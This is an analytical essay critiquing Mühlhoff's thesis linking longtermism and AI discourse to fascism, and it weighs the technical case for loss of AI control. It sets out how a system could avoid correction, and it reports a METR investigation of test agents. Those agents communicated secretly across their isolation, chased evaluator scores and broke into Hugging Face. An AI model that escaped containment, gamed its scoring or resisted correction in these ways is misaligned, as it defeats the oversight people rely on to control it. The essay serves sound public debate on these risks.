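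Mokre adds that right-wing technology ideologues reject the label. This is weak evidence against it, since people often reject accurate descriptions of themselves. But effective altruists recognise one another as members of a movement, with conferences and a forum, while TESCREAL is a category that outsiders devised. A critic therefore has to check each part of TESCREAL separately, because a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

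Mokre's review shows how easily the differences between these movements get lost. Its summary calls transhumanism and longtermism "neoreactionary ideologies", which puts MacAskill's philosophy in the same category as Yarvin's advocacy of dictatorship. It also introduces rationalism partly through the Zizians, a sect-like group from the San Francisco technology scene who are involved in several murder investigations. A few violent people on the margins of rationalism are poor evidence about its theory of probability. Mokre's remark that neoreactionaries soon took rationalism as a point of reference is more informative, but it shows only what they found useful in it.

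Kremers objects that anyone who lumps cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology should free people from the state, together with neoreaction cannot explain why the technology elite is moving to the right. He also reports that Mühlhoff thinks the ideologies share a mistake, which Mühlhoff calls *Lokalismus*, or localism. This is the belief that the intelligence sits inside the machine, and Mühlhoff also rejects it in *The Ethics of AI*. Localists then credit AI with almost magical powers, which they welcome or fear according to their politics.

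This bases the grouping on shared ideas rather than on who knows whom, but it is not enough to show that those ideas lead to fascism. A social democrat can make the same mistake about machines, and on Kremers's account politics enters only afterwards, when people decide whether the machines' supposed powers are good or bad.

### The fight over slowing AI down

The biggest problem with the bundle is that some of the people in it oppose each other. Many longtermists and rationalists want AI developed cautiously, under rules, while accelerationists want it built as fast as possible. Mühlhoff's February article accuses three men of spreading longtermism, but not all of them fit on the longtermists' side of this dispute.

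Andreessen plainly does not share the longtermists' concern with existential risk. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 lists "existential risk", along with sustainability and technology ethics, among the names of what it calls a campaign to demoralise society, and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths. It also names Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a co-author of the Italian Fascists' manifesto of 1919, among its patron saints. This gives Mühlhoff very strong evidence of an affinity with neoreaction and fascism, but the evidence comes from a man who regards the longtermists' central concern as an enemy.

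Thiel's position has changed. He was an early donor to the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist to warn of extinction by AI, and critics of TESCREAL cite ties of this kind. More recently, according to Katharina Nocun's notes to her podcast with Mühlhoff, Thiel has seriously maintained that AI regulation and the appearance of the Antichrist go hand in hand. Someone who believes that is not promoting the AI safety movement, even though he once helped fund it. Of the three men, only Musk clearly satisfies the first premise of the inference as far as longtermism is concerned.

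The quarrel continued in the 2026 US midterm elections. Andreessen's investment firm helped to fund Leading the Future, an industry campaign group, and groups in favour of AI safety campaigned against the industry's candidates. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, though AI seemed to decide few races. The article predicted that strong AI laws would become much more likely, if Trump would sign them. Not every safety campaigner is a longtermist, but a theory that puts longtermists and Andreessen in one ideological camp would not have predicted this contest.

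A defender of Mühlhoff could reply that both sides agree on the central importance of AGI, which he says unites the bundle. But opponents can agree that a technology is important, as arms manufacturers and disarmament campaigners do about nuclear weapons. The defender might add that fascist coalitions have always had internal feuds. That reply would be stronger if the two sides were competing for influence over Trump, but in the midterms one side was trying to elect people who would regulate the other.

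### What Mühlhoff has said about the connection

Mühlhoff's best defense against the charge of guilt by association is the book's milder claim of synergy, which can be true even if longtermism itself is not fascist. He still has to show that longtermism adds something to the combination, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the alliance.

In February 2025, Mühlhoff said that currents may deny their links and still reinforce each other. He was speaking of right-wing populism, the alt-right and right-wing extremism, which share enemies and voters, not of effective altruists. His defenders could extend the remark to effective altruists to answer the objection from internal conflict. But they would need to show that the opposing groups reinforce each other, which seems unlikely when they campaign for opposite laws.

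He has since discussed the book at length in interviews. The *Leipziger Zeitung* published a two-part interview on 26 July 2025, ten days after the book came out. Mühlhoff (2026), in *Guest on Jung & Naiv*, announces an interview with Tilo Jung on AI and fascism, dated 2 April 2026. Both came before Kremers's review, so he could not have been replying to it. According to Nocun's notes, he explains which "toxic ideologies" of central figures in Silicon Valley make people receptive to authoritarian ideas of society. This is a claim about causes and does not rest on association. One could test it by asking whether people who take up longtermism become more tolerant of strongmen than similar people who do not. Walli, Mokre and Kremers mention no such evidence in the book.

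Mühlhoff's wording varies in his more recent statements. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, his notice of a Swiss television interview broadcast on 8 November, Mühlhoff (2026) speaks of fascist tendencies in the *Umfeld*, or milieu, of influential AI figures. This is the wording most open to the charge of guilt by association, because a milieu consists of whoever happens to be nearby. In the same notice he also names the growing entanglement of technology companies with the state, and AI as a "technology for sorting people". Glösel's interview is headlined with the accusation that technology companies supply authoritarian states with AI to watch their citizens. These criticisms concern what companies build and whom they sell it to, and he can prove them from contracts and software without mentioning longtermism.

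## Does he ignore the technical case for AI risk?

AI could be dangerous even if Mühlhoff is right about the hype. AI companies may talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and their investors may welcome the talk because it draws attention away from what the products do today. But these motives would not show that the warnings are false.

Mühlhoff's argument is open to this objection, but no critic seems to have raised it against him by name. Walli and Mokre do not mention it in their reviews, and Kremers concentrates on the word "fascism" and on the differences between ideologies.

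Other people share his suspicion about motives. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reports that AI companies were making headlines in September with calls to slow down, and that experts did not attribute these calls to altruism. The experts may well be right, but an investor like Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, has just as strong a financial motive to call it safe. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives don't show whether the danger is real.

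### How a system could escape control

The worry is older than longtermism. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. The present-day argument has four steps:

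1. AI systems become able to plan. Such a system has a model of the world, compares the current state with a target, chooses actions and adjusts them according to the results. It need not outdo people at everything. It only needs enough skill to get around the people who are trying to correct it or switch it off.
2. Developers control its goals imperfectly. They train it with examples and scores, which only stand in for what they want. When OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the boat went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the course. A system may also behave well in training and pursue something else in conditions that the training did not cover.
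3. Oversight may fail. Engineers often cannot tell why a neural network made a decision, and people tend to trust results they cannot check. Checking every decision would slow the system to a human pace and remove much of its usefulness. Almost any target is also easier to reach for a system that keeps running, so avoiding correction can become part of the plan.
4. If a system with the wrong goal escapes correction and gains control of enough of what people need to live, it could kill everyone.

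Researchers can look for capability, faulty goals and failed oversight in existing AI systems. But the step from losing control of AI to human extinction rests on reasoning alone, because nobody can test it by experiment.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Handelsblatt (2026) that safety rules for AI are hard to write. A simple rule works for some machines, for instance that they must not touch the ground unless someone wants them to. But AI systems are so general that their possible harms are too varied to list in advance, so he proposes "behavioral red lines" instead. More capability does not remove the difficulty either. Fersen (2026), in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, criticises the hope that a country's own super-AI could protect it from an enemy's. He points out that being able to beat an opponent is different from being reliably under human control.

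Many published versions of the argument are much weaker than this. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers at Karlsruhe and Fribourg, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims that often lacked support. Many of the papers define an out-of-control AI by its consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The criticism of such papers is fair, but it does not apply to the four steps, none of which mentions consciousness. Nor does apabiz's point that AI applications process data and do not really "understand" anything. A chess program wins without understanding chess in any human sense, and a system could get around a restriction in the same way.

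The sample is also limited. The three researchers searched two databases in September 2024 and kept only English-language journal literature that dealt mainly with existential risk, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their results therefore describe the academic papers of that time and cannot show whether the best version of the argument is sound.

### Counting only people alive today

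Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They argue that longtermists get their priorities from a simple multiplication, by which even a 1 per cent chance of an event that affects virtually infinite future generations outweighs any harm that affects only the present. They think such sums let people dismiss the human rights of the living as unimportant by comparison.

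This is a good objection to some longtermists, but the technical argument doesn't need to count future people. About 8.2 billion people are alive now, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The table adds two smaller probabilities and, for illustration, a future population of 100 trillion.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives |
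|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 82 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 8 | 100,000 |

If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, someone who cares only about people alive today has ample reason to worry. Longtermism makes the practical difference when the probability is tiny, such as one in a billion, because concern for the living then gives hardly any reason to worry. If the probability is substantial, the danger would remain a public health concern even if Mühlhoff refuted longtermism completely.

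So the dispute is about the probability, and here Loi and colleagues have a stronger point. Expected value theory works best with frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips. The probabilities attached to AGI are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, and the 1 per cent above is also an assumption. However, the risk isn't zero just because its probability is unknown, and a government that does nothing because nobody can measure the risk is in effect assuming that it is very small.

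The sum also isn't enough to decide what to do. A measure that lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths, while one that left the risk unchanged would prevent none, however much it cost. Nor does a large number of expected deaths justify violating rights. AlgorithmWatch wants rights to come first, and being killed by a machine would violate a person's rights.

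The position paper also describes a different route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave society unable to coordinate against existential threats. The paper calls this route about as plausible as misaligned AI, and criticizes longtermists for neglecting it because it is harder to model. It offers no measurement of either risk, and says that the suspected bias needs empirical research. The argument would still be useful to Mühlhoff. If he is right that the technology industry is helping to destroy the rule of law in the United States, people who fear extinction by AI should fear that too, since they will need a working state to control the companies.

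### Is an AI winter coming?

Mühlhoff sees no reason why a winter, a period of disappointment and shrinking investment, should not follow the current AI boom. As Mokre summarises it, Mühlhoff's book describes three "summers" in which researchers and investors put great hope and a lot of money into AI. The first, in the 1960s, produced the conversation program ELIZA. The second, in the 1980s, produced systems that turned experts' opinions into elaborate if-then rules. The third began in the 2010s and produced today's chatbots.

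The best measurements so far suggest the opposite. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the estimate was about one hour. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

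An AI winter could still come. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Investors could also lose a lot of money while the models keep improving, just as the internet kept growing after internet shares crashed in 2000. But so far, AI capabilities have not levelled off since the book appeared in July 2025.

This does not undermine his political argument. According to Mokre, Mühlhoff fears that the AI boom will push societies towards fascism before any AI winter arrives, and faster progress makes that fear more urgent. The forecast of a winter matters mainly because it gives readers who believe it a reason to ignore the technical argument. METR's figures largely remove that reason. They do not show that anyone will die, since a system could do several days' worth of programming unaided and still follow every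 instruction.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) is a better source of evidence about control. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored them.

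This matches the technical argument quite closely up to the point of catastrophe. The agents were skilled enough to attack an outside organisation. They pursued the score in a way their developers had not intended, as the boat in CoastRunners did, and the isolation meant to contain them failed. Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove the futures in which AI escapes control. That is true of extinction, but investigators can establish whether particular agents got past a particular restriction, as METR did.

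The incident was a long way from extinction. The agents were being tested on hacking, so attacking a computer system was closer to their assigned work than it would have been for an agent booking flights. METR found no plan to harm people or take power. According to Fersen, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that current systems do not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, though it also describes progress in those abilities. Mühlhoff can therefore go on doubting what he calls "fantasies of 'AI takeover'", but he can no longer treat every loss of control as speculation.

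A defender of Mühlhoff could read the same events as a failure of corporate accountability. On this reading, the agents did what badly supervised software does, and the company that ran them without adequate safeguards is at fault. The State of California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). This view fits Mühlhoff's demand that regulators align companies instead of machines.

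It is a good reading, and safety researchers can accept nearly all of it. They would add that a company under perfect legal control still needs a technical way to keep its agents inside the test, and that a lawsuit comes after the damage. That may be enough for a break-in, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Mühlhoff's complaint that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms is a claim about people's attention, so technical evidence cannot settle it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments, they showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants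 more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

This counts against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It doesn't show what happens to research budgets or legislators' time, about which critics of longtermism have more to say. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also report that its fellowship programme placed a staff member with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is real influence, but to show distraction, one would also have to show that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to discrimination or data workers.

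AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risk seriously, but it complains that attention to AGI as a single future event displaces the question of which AI systems people want and who may build them. It also suspects that companies find extinction a convenient subject, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. This suspicion is plausible for vague warnings, but less so when someone turns the warning into a law.

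The researchers at Karlsruhe examine this step from warnings to power. Germany's research ministry funded their project, which ran from 2024 to 2025. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, they investigated whether AI could escape control, and planned to follow the literature review with interviews and a survey of experts. In the review, Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI already affects politics. They cite a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "risk of extinction from AI". They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety, a campaigning organisation, helped to draft and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

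Their example of SB 1047 does not fit the distraction thesis very well. As they describe it, the bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. Critics of those companies have long asked for liability. Their claim that Thiel and Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy is weaker still, because Andreessen treats concern about existential risk as an enemy in his manifesto.

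The review is more persuasive when it recommends studying how AI is embedded in companies and infrastructure today, because any future AI will grow out of those conditions. It borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with today's agonies. Hundreds of AI agents have since attacked another company's computers, so at least one of those worries is now a present problem.

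Mühlhoff is not the only one to make this complaint. The headline of Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *KI-Apokalypse* (2026) describes debates about the end of the world as a distraction from the core problem. Yet according to the broadcaster's summary, the economist Maximilian Kasy and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger ask how much control is realistic, which AI safety researchers also ask.

### Where Mühlhoff engages with the argument

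Mühlhoff comes closest to addressing the technical premises in his charge of localism. According to Kremers, he objects that people who locate intelligence inside the machine overlook the worldwide network of data centres and human training work that makes modern AI possible.

This usefully corrects the picture of a lone electronic brain. It also shows where people could intervene, because the system needs someone to keep supplying its data centres and workers. But it does not refute the argument about control. A company also consists of many people and buildings, and it can still pursue profit at the public's expense and lobby against the officials who try to stop it. Mühlhoff recognises this, which is why he wants to regulate companies. It matters little that no single machine contains the intelligence if a network of machines and workers produces harmful actions that nobody can correct.

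On oversight, he agrees with the people he criticises. According to heise online, he does not believe a "human in the loop" who checks what the system does offers effective protection, because in practice people lack the time. He also calls for independent bodies that can verify AI systems. Safety researchers cite the same lack of time to argue that a dangerous system might go unnoticed, whereas Mühlhoff is concerned about exploitation and the power of companies.

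Mühlhoff emphasised politics in his 2026 interviews. *Der Spiegel* published one by Torsten Kleinz and Kim Staudt on 6 June, which he lists in English as "We should definitely stop trusting AI to do everything". A safety researcher could say the same, and the title is compatible with either view of extinction risk. On *Sternstunde Philosophie* on 8 November, he and the presenter Barbara Bleisch spent an hour discussing what really threatens us in the AI race. His notice of the programme mentions only political dangers, not loss of control, although the broadcast came almost three months after METR's investigation. The notice is good evidence of his priorities, but it is only a few sentences long and may not cover everything he said on air.

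In the statements considered here, Mühlhoff answers the political use of the technical argument much more fully than the argument itself. *The Ethics of AI* sidesteps the alignment problem, and the charge of localism concerns where intelligence is located, not whether anyone can correct what it does. To answer the argument directly, he would have to argue that AI systems will not become capable enough to pose the risk, that developers can give them the right goals, that people can oversee them, or that losing control of them would stay well short of extinction. His doubts about the human in the loop make it hard for him to argue that people can oversee them.
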